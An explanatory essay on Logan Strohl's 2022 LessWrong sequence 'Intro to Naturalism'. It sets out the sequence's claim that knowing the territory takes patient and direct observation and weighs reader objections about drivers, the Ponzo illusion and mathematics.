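# Logan Strohl's "Intro to Naturalism" Sequence (LessWrong, 2022)

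## What the sequence claims, and what it means by knowing

"Intro to Naturalism" is a series of eight posts on how a person comes to know something well. Logan Strohl published it between 13 and 24 February 2022 on LessWrong, an online forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. The forum's stated purpose is to improve human reasoning and decision-making. Its regulars call that skill rationality, and some of them, including Strohl, work on ways to train it.

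Strohl dates the approach to 2013 and the name "naturalism" to only a couple of years before the posts. Between those dates, Strohl worked for a time with the Center for Applied Rationality, a Berkeley nonprofit. In April 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund concerned with humanity's long-run prospects, gave Strohl $80,000 to develop the method. Oliver Habryka, who explained the decision in the fund's *May 2021* (2021) grant report, hoped the method would help people in young fields, especially AI alignment, who get stuck because their questions are still too big and ill-defined. Habryka thought the project would quite likely produce little of value, but backed it because it might help many researchers in a way few other projects could. The report also quotes Strohl, who then described naturalism as a method for making progress "in areas where your existing concepts are leading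 you astray".

That May and June, Strohl taught a month-long online course in nature study to about two dozen people. The announcement, *Study Nature With Me!* (2021), invited anyone who wanted to learn about the living things nearby without relying on someone else to say what was worth knowing. *Announcing "Original Seeing With a Focus On Life"* (2021) explains Strohl's larger hunch that people who finished the course would be able to study their own minds, or nearly anything else, the way a naturalist studies nature. Strohl called the early feedback promising but said more data was needed, and put a free solo version online.

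The posts of 2022 have a narrower job. Strohl (2022), in *Intro to Naturalism*, states a single goal, which is to communicate the meaning of one sentence: "Knowing the territory takes patient and direct observation." The posts take that sentence more or less a term at a time, and on LessWrong's *Naturalism* index page they carry these dates:

- *Intro to Naturalism: Orientation*, 13 February
- *Knowing*, 13 February
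- *The Territory*, 15 February
- *Interlude: On Realness*, 17 February
- *Observation*, 19 February
- *Direct Observation*, 21 February
- *Patient Observation*, 23 February
- *Naturalism*, 24 February

Strohl wrote the sentence because Duncan Sabien, another LessWrong writer, insisted on a description of naturalism in one short sentence. Sabien helped so much with the essays that the two went back and forth over whether to name him as a coauthor. In the acknowledgements to *Naturalism*, Strohl takes credit for the vast majority of the text, with the exception of *Orientation*, "of which I am probably more editor than author". That post lists both as authors, while the other seven list only Strohl. The "I" in *Orientation* still refers to Strohl, which puzzled at least one reader, and some of the post's best-known images may well be Sabien's wording of Strohl's view.

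### One watch, and a sky full of bears

The phrase "the map is not the territory" goes back to the Polish-American philosopher Alfred Korzybski. A person's map is the set of concepts, beliefs and expectations that the person has about the world, and the territory is the world itself. LessWrong's *map and territory* page has the example of someone who assumes that every neighbourhood is as safe, or as unsafe, as the one they grew up in. The usual moral is that one should correct the map. Strohl is after something that has to happen earlier, which is noticing at a given moment whether one is attending to the map or to the world. (Strohl also uses "territory" in a narrower sense, for what is made of something other than one's own perceptions and interpretations.)

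*Orientation* makes the case with an old saying that someone with one watch knows the time, but someone with two is never sure. If the two watches differ by four minutes, their owner knows that at least one is wrong by two minutes or more. Someone with a single watch may have the same error and no hint of it. Strohl compares the single reading to a calculation done without regard for significant digits. It looks more exact than it is, and the owner really knows only "what time it *almost* is".

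Strohl compares concepts to the single watch. They reduce far more information than anyone could handle to one clear answer, without stating a margin of error. They are also comforting, so people rely on them.

The leaning is so hard to catch because most concepts look much more like the things they stand for than constellations do. Anyone can point out the Great Bear without believing that there is a bear in the sky, because the drawing looks so little like the stars. Strohl's example of a harder case is a rubber eraser, taken from Yudkowsky's fan novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. Harry thinks of the eraser as one object with its own rules, such as that it removes pencil marks, and keeps his beliefs about rubber molecules somewhere else. He then realises that no separate law of physics governs erasers, and that the division into an eraser level and a molecule level exists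 only in his head, while in reality there are only quarks following simple laws.

The passage is an odd fit in one respect, because Harry gets past "eraser" by using physics to replace one set of concepts with a better one, and people can't see quarks by looking at an eraser. Strohl presumably wants people to notice things they can observe directly, such as the crumbs it leaves or the give of the rubber. But the argument needs only the point that "eraser" leaves things out and that a person using the concept does not notice the omission.

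Strohl concedes that most of the time nobody needs to know how far off the watch is. Concepts are usually a clear improvement on the flood of detail they replace, and they are everywhere because they are usually good enough. "Naturalism" is itself a concept of this kind, a somewhat arbitrary grouping of habits that matches no boundary in the world. Strohl uses it anyway because people find it hard to take an interest in a set of vaguely related points. Strohl worries about the rare moment when the difference between what is happening and one's interpretation of it becomes crucial. Some people will not notice such a moment because they do not know that they are interpreting, and others will notice it but not know how to set the interpretation aside.

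Strohl offers no rule for telling those moments from ordinary ones. A footnote to *Knowing* calls stock distinctions, such as tacit versus explicit knowledge, useful but also "curiosity-stoppers", because a familiar label makes it seem that there is nothing left to find out. Stopping curiosity is good most of the time and bad some of the time, and Strohl admits to often being unable to tell which. One reader, who depends on ready-made frames to remember anything, at first found the prospect "scary". By the end of the series, this reader had settled on keeping the frames and making enough direct observations to find out when they are off. This mild version of the approach is consistent with *Orientation*.

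### What Strohl does not try to do

Strohl believes the sentence is true but says the series will not argue for it. The posts will not give evidence, answer counterarguments, explain what would change Strohl's mind, or teach the method. Strohl grants that readers are right to want evidence and argument for a claim, but says that explaining what the words mean without misleading anyone is enough for now. One reader admired the writing but wanted a statement of purpose, and compared the series to a workshop where nobody ever mentions what the techniques are for. When another reader recommended trying the guidance in the posts, Strohl joked that they hardly contained any.

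Strohl also promises not to argue that naturalism is important, "at least, not directly or on purpose". The qualification is needed because, a little earlier in the same post, Strohl calls naturalism "an important facet of mature rationalist practice" and says it is mostly missing from the community's toolkit. The series doesn't support that claim of importance. Readers can instead ask whether its terms are clear, and whether the sentence fits the examples Strohl picked to explain it.

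### The name

Strohl uses "naturalism" with biology in mind, which contrasts the natural with the artificial. Most people on LessWrong, like most philosophers, use the word for the view that nothing supernatural exists. Natural history came before formal experiments, and its practitioners mostly went to where the animals were, watched carefully and wrote down what they saw. Strohl names Darwin, Audubon and Goodall as people who worked this way.

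Strohl mostly studies the mind, and describes the method as natural history extended into phenomenology, the study of experience from the inside. In Strohl's view, early phenomenologists such as Husserl and Heidegger tended to examine experiences under something like clinical conditions, in deep meditation or in thought experiments. A naturalist in Strohl's sense learns to notice an experience where it normally occurs, in the middle of an ordinary day.

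The name "naturalism" confused readers. One read *Orientation* and *Knowing*, skimmed the last post for a definition, and still wasn't sure whether this was the philosophical doctrine, so they pasted a couple of the posts into ChatGPT and asked. *Orientation* explains the term near the top, but the reader had missed it, and the rest sounded vaguely like the naturalism they knew. This is a clear example of the single watch. Strohl replied that the word had predictably confused many people and had turned out to be a poor choice, though a sensible one for someone with Strohl's background. Strohl later considered renaming the discipline.

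### Deep mastery

*Knowing* begins with a quiz about water. Strohl asks three questions for each of five kinds of knowledge, and tells readers not to worry about the exact borders between the kinds. Strohl wants them to feel how much the word "know" covers.

| Kind of knowledge | One of the questions, reworded | What a "yes" shows |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | Do you know what glaciers consist of? | You are not lost when someone mentions water |
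| Facts | Do you know the boiling point of water? | You have at least a few accurate pieces of information |
| Identification | Do you know how water sounds as it fills a cup? | You can recognise water when you meet it |
| Models | Do you know what a night in the freezer does to a bottle of beer? | You can predict what water will do, even in situations you have never been in |
| Practical mastery | Do you know how to swim? | When you deal with water, things go more or less as you intend |

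Each kind of knowing comes in degrees. Someone with a rudimentary model of why it rains could write a short paragraph about it, while someone with a rich model could write several essays. Practical knowledge also varies, so the reader who reported spilling water from the coffee pot one time in ten can still have some mastery of pouring.

Strohl uses "deep mastery" to mean a combination of extensive familiarity, plenty of accurate facts, rich predictive models, and practical skill across a wide variety of situations. This is what "knowing" means in the sentence. Strohl no longer lists identification separately, and the later examples treat it as part of familiarity.

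Strohl's main illustration is driving. Strohl says Americans average nearly an hour a day in cars, and someone who does most of a household's driving has plausibly driven for more than three thousand hours over ten years. Such a driver recognises potholes, high beams and erratic drivers. They could tell a curious fourteen-year-old which fluids a car needs and how often. If the car breaks down, they pull over because they know, without working it out, that other cars will come up fast from behind. If paid enough, they could write a hundred pages on how driving works. Most importantly, their knowledge has become integrated, so they signal a turn in mid-conversation, slow for a swerving car without deciding to, and notice when their own car feels off.

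Strohl's example is about mastery of driving, and Strohl says explicitly that such a driver might not be able to fix a breakdown. One reader was surprised by the example because they had no strong model of how a car works, but the example doesn't require one. The same reader made a better point about exercise, which is that enough experience might make someone good at it while their model of it stays thin or even wrong. Deep mastery requires a good model too, so a capable athlete with mistaken ideas about muscles would fall short of it.

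### What follows from "takes"

At the end of *Knowing* Strohl spells the sentence out as a conditional. If you want deep mastery of some part of the territory, you will have to observe it patiently and directly. Write M for deep mastery of a thing and O for patient and direct observation of it, and the claim is

M → O.

Strohl claims that observation is necessary for deep mastery, but does not assert the converse, O → M. Observation may be nowhere near sufficient, so someone who watches birds patiently for thirty years and never understands them is not a counterexample. The only counterexample would be a person who has deep mastery of something but never observed it in the way Strohl means. The claim also doesn't cover lesser knowledge, such as the boiling point of water, which anybody can learn from a book.

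Part of the claim is true almost by definition, because deep mastery of a thing involves some contact with it. Nobody can recognise the sound of pouring water without having heard some, or become a good swimmer without getting wet. The more Strohl requires for something to count as knowing, the harder the claim is to dispute, but the less informative it becomes. Its substance has to be the further idea that ordinary contact is not enough and that the contact must be patient and, in Strohl's special sense of the word, direct.

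The conditional also leaves open how useful observation is to someone who does not need deep mastery. A reader doing research pointed this out in the comments. This reader cared most about making contact with a problem at all, like an expedition that marks a possible route through a jungle and leaves the road to the builders, and did not need deep mastery for that. Strohl accepted this and suggested that the series was probably a letter to aspiring rationalists, who in Strohl's view are going about rationality wrongly if their methods do not aim at deep mastery.

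### Textbooks and dogs

One reader who cared a great deal about deep mastery doubted that direct observation was the fastest way to reach it. To learn biology, they would start by opening some textbooks, "not staring at my dog and hoping I'd understand how he worked", and turn to examples and direct experience later. They added that they might be misunderstanding what direct observation meant.

This objection does not refute the sentence, because Strohl does not say that observation is the fastest route or that it should come first. A student who reads for two years and then spends ten in the field or at the bench satisfies the condition. One who only reads may collect excellent facts and good models, but will not recognise much under a microscope or keep a cell culture alive, and so lacks deep mastery as Strohl defines it. Staring at the dog would never reveal that he has cells, but this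 shows only that observation with the naked eye is insufficient, which Strohl never denied.

Strohl comes closest to answering this in *Naturalism*, which says that school, books and organised science can help you orient yourself and make sense of what you observe, but that the one key to knowledge is the eagerness to go out day after day and look for yourself. In the comments there, Strohl lists scholarship, philosophy and naturalism as three intellectual nutrients, and so doesn't seem to oppose textbooks. The reader still has a fair complaint about when to look for yourself and how much. Most people who take up biology have limited time, and *Knowing* doesn't help them decide how much of it to spend observing the dog. The same reader also had some sympathy with Strohl, and distrusted many ready-made concepts, especially those from psychology. Where the textbooks are that unreliable, the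 case for looking early is much stronger.

### Did the drivers ever look?

The other objection is more serious because it comes from Strohl's own example. Someone rereading *Knowing* combined two of its claims, which were, as the reader put them, that most Americans have deep mastery of driving and that deep mastery requires patient and direct observation. The reader could not decide whether most Americans have in fact observed driving that way. (Strohl's claim covers only people with thousands of hours at the wheel, but the same difficulty applies to them.) Drivers have certainly not slowed down to look as deliberately as Strohl recommends, but they have spent many hours trying things, seeing what happens, and adjusting.

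If those hours count as patient and direct observation, the sentence is true of drivers, but it means little more than that mastery takes long practice with attention to the results. Few people would dispute that, and millions do it without having heard of naturalism. If the hours don't count, drivers are a counterexample to the sentence. Strohl could deny that drivers have deep mastery, but would then have to give up the illustration that *Knowing* relies on most.

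The driver's fluency seems at first to make the problem worse, because someone who slows down without deciding to, or signals in the middle of a conversation, appears to be relying on a familiar map more than observing. A reasonable defence is that the condition concerns how people gain mastery, and learners watch the mirrors and the kerb closely in their first few weeks. Strohl remarks that drivers acquired most of what they know while developing the skills and habits needed to drive safely. They could have observed closely then, with habit taking over later.

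On balance, it seems better for Strohl to accept that the drivers did observe, even though this leaves a weaker claim. Strohl's claim is then that mastery takes a certain kind of observation, not that anyone needs a discipline called naturalism to do it. A driver with a wrong expectation hits the kerb or gets honked at within seconds, so even a careless learner gets corrected, but a wrong idea about one's own motives can go uncorrected for years. A deliberate practice of looking would be useful in areas like that, which fits Strohl's 2021 description to the fund of a method for areas where a person's existing concepts mislead. It remains unclear how much of a commuter's three thousand hours was spent observing patiently, and how much was spent observing directly.

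## The territory, and observing it directly

Whether a commuter observes the road directly depends on what Strohl means by "territory", "observation" and "direct". Strohl gives each word its own post.

### Lost with a good map

Strohl (2022), in *The Territory*, describes getting lost in a national park with a paper map, a compass and no phone signal. Strohl had used maps since childhood and knew that they are drawings of the land, but kept checking where Canyon Trail met Overlook Trail, walking a little, and checking again. As Strohl grew more worried, Strohl spent more time looking at the map, holding it upright at eye level, where it blocked the view. Eventually, probably out of tiredness, Strohl let it drop a little and saw a creek to the left and a steep hill ahead, which the map showed as a squiggly blue line and crowded contour lines. From then on Strohl mostly watched the land, used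 the map to predict what would come next, and soon found the car.

The map was accurate, and Strohl still used it on the way out. Strohl's mistake was treating the map as the place to get through and the body as a sort of game controller. Strohl grants that people can learn a lot by working on their maps, such as by spelling out what they expect or asking someone who knows more, but thinks a cartographer should nearly always be looking at the world.

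One reader, who had used a map and compass for almost as long as they could remember, recommended reading about how landforms develop. The theory in a school textbook on the subject had changed how they saw landscapes and led them to look at the land more closely. When making geological maps, they would predict what the ground was going to do and soon find out whether they were right.

### The SIM card tool

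Original seeing is Strohl's name for looking at a thing while loosening one's familiar concepts of it. Strohl began to study it under that name in 2018, using the small metal pin that opens a phone's SIM tray. Strohl put the pin on a table, wrote down what it was, described its shape and colour, and tried to notice each interpretation. For example, what looked like shadows cast by an object might have been parts of a flat drawing. To weaken the idea of what the pin was for, Strohl listed other uses, such as planting snapdragon seeds or scratching a name into a rock. Strohl also made and tested predictions. One was that the pin would taste sharp and metallic, but Strohl's notes describe the flavour as "calm, cool, perhaps lightly florid".

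By the end, Strohl felt it was disrespectful to call the object a SIM card tool, since the name describes only what Strohl does with it. Strohl concluded that "the territory" had until then accidentally meant a much bigger and more complicated map. It now meant what is "made of something other than my own perceptions and interpretations", which resists expectations by its own rules and is unaffected by what anyone thinks. The creek in the park fits this definition because it was there whether or not Strohl looked up from the blue line. With the pin, the best evidence of resistance is the taste, because it contradicted a prediction, while the list of other uses came from Strohl's imagination.

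Strohl thinks concepts can be useful. In a passage Strohl quotes, Yudkowsky points out that tigers evolved gradually, are not all alike, and do not exist at the level of fundamental physics. Strohl agrees, but still thinks it is useful and correct to talk about tigers. The name fits real patterns in the world, provided that the concept tells people what to expect. For example, someone who hears that there is a tiger in the next field has learned something important about the field.

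The definition is harder to apply to the mind. Strohl mostly studies experience, and a territory that excludes one's own perceptions seems to exclude most of what naturalism is for. In comments under the post, Strohl writes that people tend to assume the line between map and territory is the line between inside and outside, when in fact their own minds are part of the territory. Strohl thinks this is why Focusing, a technique of attending to vague bodily feelings, helps so many people, because it requires contact with the feelings themselves. The definition probably needs the words "of it" added, so that the territory excludes only one's perceptions and interpretations *of it*. Someone studying their own anger would then count the anger as territory and their belief that they are perfectly calm as map.

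*How To Observe Abstract Objects*, a written workshop by Strohl, divides original seeing into two capacities. Perceptual immediacy is awareness of low-level sensations before one has done much to process them, and perceptual dexterity is the ability to process a perception in many different ways. Participants spend five minutes with an object and tap a leg whenever they notice something new. They then list what earned them taps and what else they could have tried, and spend another five minutes with it. Strohl did this with a pair of scissors, and expected the lettering to feel different from the plastic around it, which it didn't. Strohl also tried being concerned for the scissors, and noticed that they were dirty. (Strohl had tried versions of this exercise with about 75 people, and advises anyone who feels that they are going crazy to stop.)

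Dexterity adds layers of perception. Concern for a pair of scissors, for example, is an extra way of looking rather than a raw sensation, and so are the imagined snapdragon seeds. Strohl describes the work with the pin as stripping away layers of perception, which fits immediacy much better than dexterity.

### Seventeen steps

*Observation* takes its main distinction, between seeing and observing, from Arthur Conan Doyle's story "A Scandal in Bohemia". Watson has climbed the stairs to Sherlock Holmes's room hundreds of times but cannot say how many steps there are. Holmes knows there are seventeen because he has observed them as well as seen them. Strohl guesses that Watson formed a concept of the stairs from a few early impressions, and that on each later climb he notices just enough to recognise stairs, then attends to the concept. Strohl uses "observation" to mean actual contact with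 the territory, which Watson mostly lacks.

Strohl cannot say how many steps are at home either, and never misses one. This bears on the drivers because it shows that people can move competently through a place they see without observing. It does not refute Strohl's sentence, since using a staircase without missing a step falls well short of deep mastery. Strohl is more worried about things people see every day and get wrong, such as how they make requests of their child or why they stay in a career. A parent who wrongly believes they have observed how they make requests is unlikely to start paying attention to it.

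Strohl also describes someone who meets an attractive person at a party. They notice the attraction, a smile, and their own curiosity about whether the interest is mutual, and Strohl counts each of these as an observation. They then spend a week comparing people who have and haven't liked them before, guessing at the other person's taste, and finally wondering whether they deserve love, all without collecting any data. When they meet the other person for coffee, they are so distracted by a disaster at work that they learn almost nothing from an hour of conversation.

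Holmes's count is an odd example, though, because counting requires the concepts of a step and a number. One reader argued that people have to compress what they sense into something like "17 steps" before they have an observation to store. Strohl replied that observing has little to do with storing, and that more direct observations are harder to retrieve because they fit one's existing concepts less well. Strohl could describe the chickens on a bus in a recent film, and the colour of their eggs, but would have had to work to reconstruct the plot. On this account, Holmes attached the label "seventeen" to his observation afterwards.

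Learning a label first can also help people observe. One reader learned from Robert Macfarlane's book *Landmarks* that a "smeuse" is a hole in a hedge made by passing animals, and suddenly started noticing smeuses. The same reader had once logged samples from coal exploration wells using a fixed list of terms. Going through the list at every metre kept them observant when they were bored, and the last item was to note what was different. Strohl, who is relatively non-verbal, could not see why vocabulary should matter to observing. The reader's examples are a good answer, and they make it hard to treat concepts only as obstacles to observation.

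### Processing distance

As children, Strohl and a younger brother learned that electrons repel each other, so things never perfectly touch, and used this as a defence for poking. *Direct Observation* accepts the physics but points out that a poke is still very different from pointing at someone from three metres away. Similarly, nobody experiences the territory unmediated, since the brain turns nerve signals into a separate feeling of pressure. But some experiences are much closer to the territory than others. Processing distance is how far an experience is from the thing it is about. The pressure on a fingertip is close to the electrical repulsion there, while the plan to annoy one's brother is much further from it, though still related.

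This is also why a naturalist who wants to learn about the world pays so much attention to their own experience. In a later discussion, Strohl gives the example of a straw in a glass of water. Someone can ask why the straw bends, or why it looks bent. Strohl expects the second question to lead sooner to the behaviour of light, because it doesn't start from a mistake about what the person observed.

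Strohl suggested a test for processing distance in an unused draft, later posted in the comments on *Observation*. The test is how easily one would feel the conflict with reality if an expectation were wrong. Strohl had believed for years, without knowing any cats, that cats love fresh chicken, beef and seafood, and the same claim appeared on several websites. Then Strohl adopted a kitten called Adagio, who spat out chicken, steak and shrimp.

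Imagination could not have corrected the belief, because the imagined Adagio ate eagerly. Strohl considers reading somewhat closer to the territory than imagining, since people who write about cats have usually met some. If Strohl had expected Adagio to like oranges, a search would have helped, because cats supposedly hate citrus. Strohl offered him an orange to check, and he backed away. Robin Goins, who read early drafts, wasn't sure that reading is any closer than imagining, because reading only updates one map from another. But Goins added that a map can direct someone to the right part of the territory, as happened with the orange.

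The test has to be about a particular question. Offering Adagio chicken is an excellent way to find out whether Adagio likes chicken but a poor way to find out whether cats in general do, as Strohl more or less acknowledges. Physical closeness matters less than one might expect. Strohl compares a snake lying a few metres from a cello recital with a person who hears a scratchy recording of it decades later. The person has a fair chance of discovering a mistake about the music, while the snake can sense some vibrations but has almost no chance of doing so.

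### Presence, personhood and sensation

Strohl breaks contact down into three conditions, and there is no contact if any of them is missing altogether. Presence means that the thing itself is there to be contacted. Strohl cannot make much contact with a brother's arm when the brother is in another city. Personhood means that a mind is taking part. Under a general anaesthetic, Strohl could not make contact with the arm even if it brushed Strohl's finger. Sensation means that there is something to feel, such as pressure on the skin. Frostbite that had killed the nerves would remove that sensation.

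Presence, personhood and sensation are all matters of degree. For someone studying arms, a real arm has more presence than a photograph, a photograph more than a memory, and a memory more than an arm in a novel. Goins at first thought it was wrong to rank photographs above memories, because a memory is often what Goins wants to examine. A memory has a good deal of presence when someone is studying the memory itself, so the ranking holds only for someone studying arms. Personhood drops when people are distracted or avoid engaging with an unwelcome subject. Sensation drops when they wear gloves and, Strohl says, when their expectations overwrite what their senses deliver.

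People can sometimes make an abstract thing more present too. In *How To Observe Abstract Objects*, Strohl does this with quantification by weighing and measuring whatever is nearby. Strohl held a knife beside a ruler, tried to cut shortbread into slices a third of an inch thick, and found it hard to miss the guesswork in measurement, which is easy to think of as precise.

These conditions make the earlier cases easier to compare. In the week after the party the other person is absent, so presence is low. Watson is on the stairs, but his mind is elsewhere, as is the coffee drinker's. An experienced commuter is probably in Watson's position for much of the drive, and becomes fully present when another car swerves. By this standard many of those three thousand hours were not very direct. They seem more direct under the test Strohl applied to the cat, because a driver with a wrong expectation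 about the road tends to find out at once. So Strohl's two accounts of directness can give different answers, as they do for drivers.

### The Ponzo illusion

Strohl illustrates lost sensation with the Ponzo illusion, in which two horizontal lines of equal length lie across a pair of converging lines that look like railway tracks. The upper line usually looks longer. Strohl explains that viewers take it to be further away, so it would have to be longer to fill the same width of the picture. To see the lines as equal, a viewer has to "peel off a thick layer of perceptual interpretation", which Strohl compares to taking off one's gloves and touching the snow.

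One reader thought Strohl had this backwards. In this reader's view, the raw observation is that the top line looks longer, and the idea that the lines ought to look equal is an extra layer justified by geometry and theories of perception. Other readers found ways to see the lines as equal. One first tried to ignore the tracks, but thought this reduced contact with the image, and then treated the picture as flat blobs of colour, which seemed to increase it. Another imagined the lines as magnets hovering above each other over a maglev track, and so saw them as equal by adding an interpretation.

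Research on the illusion doesn't settle the dispute. Strohl's explanation is a standard one, although *Linear perspective cues and texture gradients in perceptual reescaling*, a PLOS ONE paper, describes it as one of several theories. In *Perceiving object size in pictures involves high-level processing*, Altan and colleagues (2025) tested a similar illusion and found it stronger with realistic backgrounds than with simple ones, and generally stronger when the scene was upright. That supports Strohl's view that how the viewer interprets the whole scene matters. But they also note that activity in the primary visual cortex, an early stage of visual processing, mirrors the illusory size. That gives the reader some support, because it casts doubt on the idea that viewers have an earlier, accurate experience underneath the illusion.

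The philosopher of science N. R. Hanson objected more generally to the idea of layers. According to Feser (2025), Hanson thought it was a mistake to divide seeing into a visual experience and a separate act of interpretation. The retinal image cannot be the uninterpreted experience, because someone who is drunk or distracted may fail to see the sun even though their retinas register it as usual.

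The reader and Strohl are probably using "raw" in different senses. The reader means what comes first in experience, which here is the unequal look. Strohl wants sensations that correspond closely to the lines on the page, and the equal look does that better. The two senses usually apply to the same sensations, but not in an illusion. Strohl needs the sense about correspondence, which makes the picture of removing layers misleading, since the best way to get closer to the lines may be to add something. Someone who lays a ruler on the page will find out whether the lines are equal more easily than someone who tries to remove layers from the experience. The test from the cat example works with either sense, because it depends only on how easily a mistake would be discovered.

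### Thermometers and fingers

Ahmed (2025), in *The epistemological status of the direct and indirect observation distinction*, disputes the assumption that direct observation is better in principle. A method can be direct because the observer is close to the thing or uses no instruments, but neither makes it more reliable. A referee standing beside a foul may make the wrong call, which video may then correct. Ahmed takes another example from the philosopher Hasok Chang. People first trusted thermoscopes, the forerunners of thermometers, because the readings agreed with how warm things felt, but later used them to correct their sense of warmth.

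Because confidence comes in degrees, Ahmed also doubts that anyone can use it to divide observation into exactly two kinds, though a vague distinction between methods might work as a rule of thumb. This is compatible with Strohl's account, because processing distance is a gradient and Strohl never says where "direct" begins.

The thermometer is a harder case. If processing distance means the number of steps between the world and the experience, then a hand in the bathwater is closer than a reading on a dial, yet the dial is more reliable about the temperature. Treating directness as a matter of degree doesn't solve this, because the hand can still rank above the dial. Strohl can avoid the problem by keeping the test, on which the thermometer counts as more direct about temperature because it exposes a wrong guess more readily. But then "direct" no longer favours the naked senses, although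 the discussion of gloves and snow suggests it should. Bare hands can still teach someone what cold water feels like, which a thermometer can't, and Strohl's deep mastery includes that sort of familiarity.

### Benya's objection

The most probing challenge came from a reader, Benya, who works on AGI alignment, the problem of getting a very capable artificial intelligence to act as people intend. Much of what Strohl wrote matched how Benya's best work feels, but Benya does not seem to observe anything while doing it. Benya starts with a vague intuition and thinks about it until it perhaps becomes a concept that makes sense, or uses one part of the map to fill in another.

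Benya's clearest example was mathematics. A mathematician seems to look only at a map, yet a proof can fail by its own rules, contrary to expectations, which is how Strohl says territory behaves. Benya considered whether mathematics must therefore be territory, but was uncomfortable with this because of physics. The rules of mathematics constrain a physicist calculating what a theory implies just as firmly, but it seems important to say that only the experiment touches the physical world.

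The problem is worse in Einstein's case. Arthur Eddington tested general relativity by observation, and Einstein supposedly said that if the result had gone against him he would have felt sorry for God, because the theory was correct, though Benya found slightly different versions of the story. Einstein had few observations that favoured the theory over Newton's, and mathematics alone could not show that it was true of the world. So his philosophical sense of how physics works must have been able to correct him. Benya asked whether any useful thinking counts as thinking inside the map if this doesn't.

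Benya later added a drawing of a box of interlocking gears. Someone who understands gears can work out from the drawing that if the top left gear turns anticlockwise, so does the bottom right one. If they had expected the opposite, they would correct themselves by reasoning, without ever having touched the machine.

Benya can usually feel a difference between dealing with the real thing and making up stories about it, even when no new data is coming in. Three possible conclusions therefore seemed wrong to Benya: that Strohl's sentence is false because people sometimes reach deep understanding just by thinking, that thinking is useful but never enough for deep mastery, and that Benya's way of working is doomed.

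Benya's solution was to redefine observation as bringing one's anticipations into contact with something that has a reasonably good chance of correcting them, so that they reflect the territory better. By this definition, calculating how stars form can count as observing stars, and so can recording data from a telescope. Climbing the stairs absent-mindedly barely counts as observation, if at all. The anticipations must include the unspoken ones that guide what a person does, a point Strohl strongly agreed with. Benya was still unsure what to say about searching the internet or asking an expert.

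Strohl also thought it obvious that people doing mathematics are in contact with the territory, and suspected that how good they are at it depends a lot on how faithfully they keep up that contact. Strohl now identified the territory as "the thing that resists expectation", and took the directness of an observation to be the ease with which a wrong expectation meets resistance that one recognises as such. This is very close to Benya's definition. Earlier, in reply to Benya's first comment, Strohl had called the distinction between map and territory a kind of cognitive first aid, which works like a tourniquet and is no substitute for the rest of medicine. (Strohl warned that these comments sounded more confident than they were.)

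Sabien suggested that mathematics is a map that fits its territory unusually closely. Another reader proposed what seems a better idea, that a formal system is a territory of its own and the link between it and anything outside it is a map. This accounts for both the physicist and gear examples. The physicist can use the algebra to correct mistakes about the algebra, but can't tell from the algebra alone whether the stars follow it. Similarly, reasoning from the drawing will expose a mistake about how the drawn gears must turn, but someone has to open the real box to find out whether a gear has lost its teeth.

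So the contrast between map and territory still holds, but it no longer divides activities into looking and thinking. One has to ask which mistakes each activity could expose. Someone who muses for a week after a party might discover that their guesses contradict each other, but they won't discover whether the other person likes them. Einstein's confidence is weaker evidence than Benya makes it, because there is more demand for stories about physicists who were sure and right than about those who were sure and wrong. His case shows that thought can reach the truth with little data, but not how often it does.

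Under Benya's definition, whether something counts as observation also depends on what the person might still be wrong about. Benya says that people counting the numbers on their own bedroom clock are hardly observing, because they are already very confident of the answer. That seems right about the clock, but people who are confident can still be wrong. Strohl, for example, had no doubt about what a SIM card tool was but was wrong about how it would taste.

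## Patience, the practice, and what it applies to

The SIM card pin stayed on the table for as long as Strohl wanted to look at it, but things like confusion, or the way someone argues with their brother, last a few seconds and may not come back for days. Anyone who wants to observe them has to be ready many times.

Strohl (2022), in *Patient Observation*, calls patience the foundation of naturalism. Without it, Strohl thinks, direct observation gives people only "a bag of tricks" that they use when it is convenient and enjoyable, not when they most need to. For example, someone might spend a fascinating hour observing a pair of scissors but never think to observe a quarrel that closely while it is happening. Strohl suspects that patience is a single capacity, but describes it through three kinds of behaviour: tenacity, openness and thoroughness.

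### Marathons, ravens and pens

Tenacity is the ability to make small, consistent efforts. Strohl compares it to training for a marathon rather than running the race. On most days runners cover a comfortable distance at a comfortable pace, and the hard part is repeating this for months. Strohl thinks contact with the territory takes the same repeated effort, because people lose contact with whatever they are observing and have to keep returning to it. If they keep returning and observe directly each time, Strohl expects their perception to "inevitably" become more accurate.

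That seems too strong. Watson returned to his stairs hundreds of times without learning how many there were, and someone could write down the same misreading of a colleague every day for a year. Strohl can exclude Watson's case because Watson wasn't observing directly, but then the learning comes mostly from direct observation, and tenacity only adds opportunities for it.

Openness is the ability to observe without being desperate for an answer. Strohl's example is a country walk that included photographing something under a leaf that was either an insect nest or a fungus, peering through a hedge at the neighbours' crop, and asking a dog whether she could smell Strohl's cat. Then a raven rolled over in the air directly overhead. Strohl had heard that ravens do this and had seen pictures, but was awestruck and shouted congratulations to the bird. Strohl then imagines a different walk, taken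 to find out whether the local ravens can do acrobatics. All the ravens that weren't flying would have been frustrating, Strohl would not have looked under any leaves, and the roll would have been a relief because it settled the question. Strohl adds that taking such a walk would never have occurred to anyone, or at least not to Strohl.

Thoroughness means observing from many angles, well past the point where a thing feels familiar. A person can see at most three faces of a cubic puzzle box at once, so to see the rest they must turn the box or move around it. Some of this happens by accident if the box sits on a desk and they keep glancing at it. Strohl connects this with a "50/50 rule" from Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality. As Strohl interprets it, half of a person's progress on a problem comes while they are deliberately working on it, and the other half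 while they are doing other things, such as riding the bus or playing with their kids. Strohl offers no measurements, so the rule is best read as a rule of thumb.

People can also look for new angles on purpose, using the perceptual dexterity that Strohl's scissors exercise trains. When Strohl sees a pen as a pen, the button and the slim barrel stand out, and Strohl doesn't notice the clip's reflection in the metal. When Strohl thinks "goose" instead, the hole at the tip looks like a flaw in an otherwise aerodynamic nose. When Strohl thinks "aggression", the clip stands out, along with how much force it would take to snap it off and leave a sharp edge. Strohl also likes to ask what sort of boat a thing would be, and decides the pen would be a sleek racing boat with a silver sail.

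The goose and the aggression both led Strohl to real features of the pen that are easy to overlook. The boat seems to add little beyond the fact that the pen is slim and shiny. But Strohl mostly uses the boat question when stuck on a problem, and says there is nothing special about boats. The question is useful if it gets someone unstuck, though they still have to go back and look at the problem.

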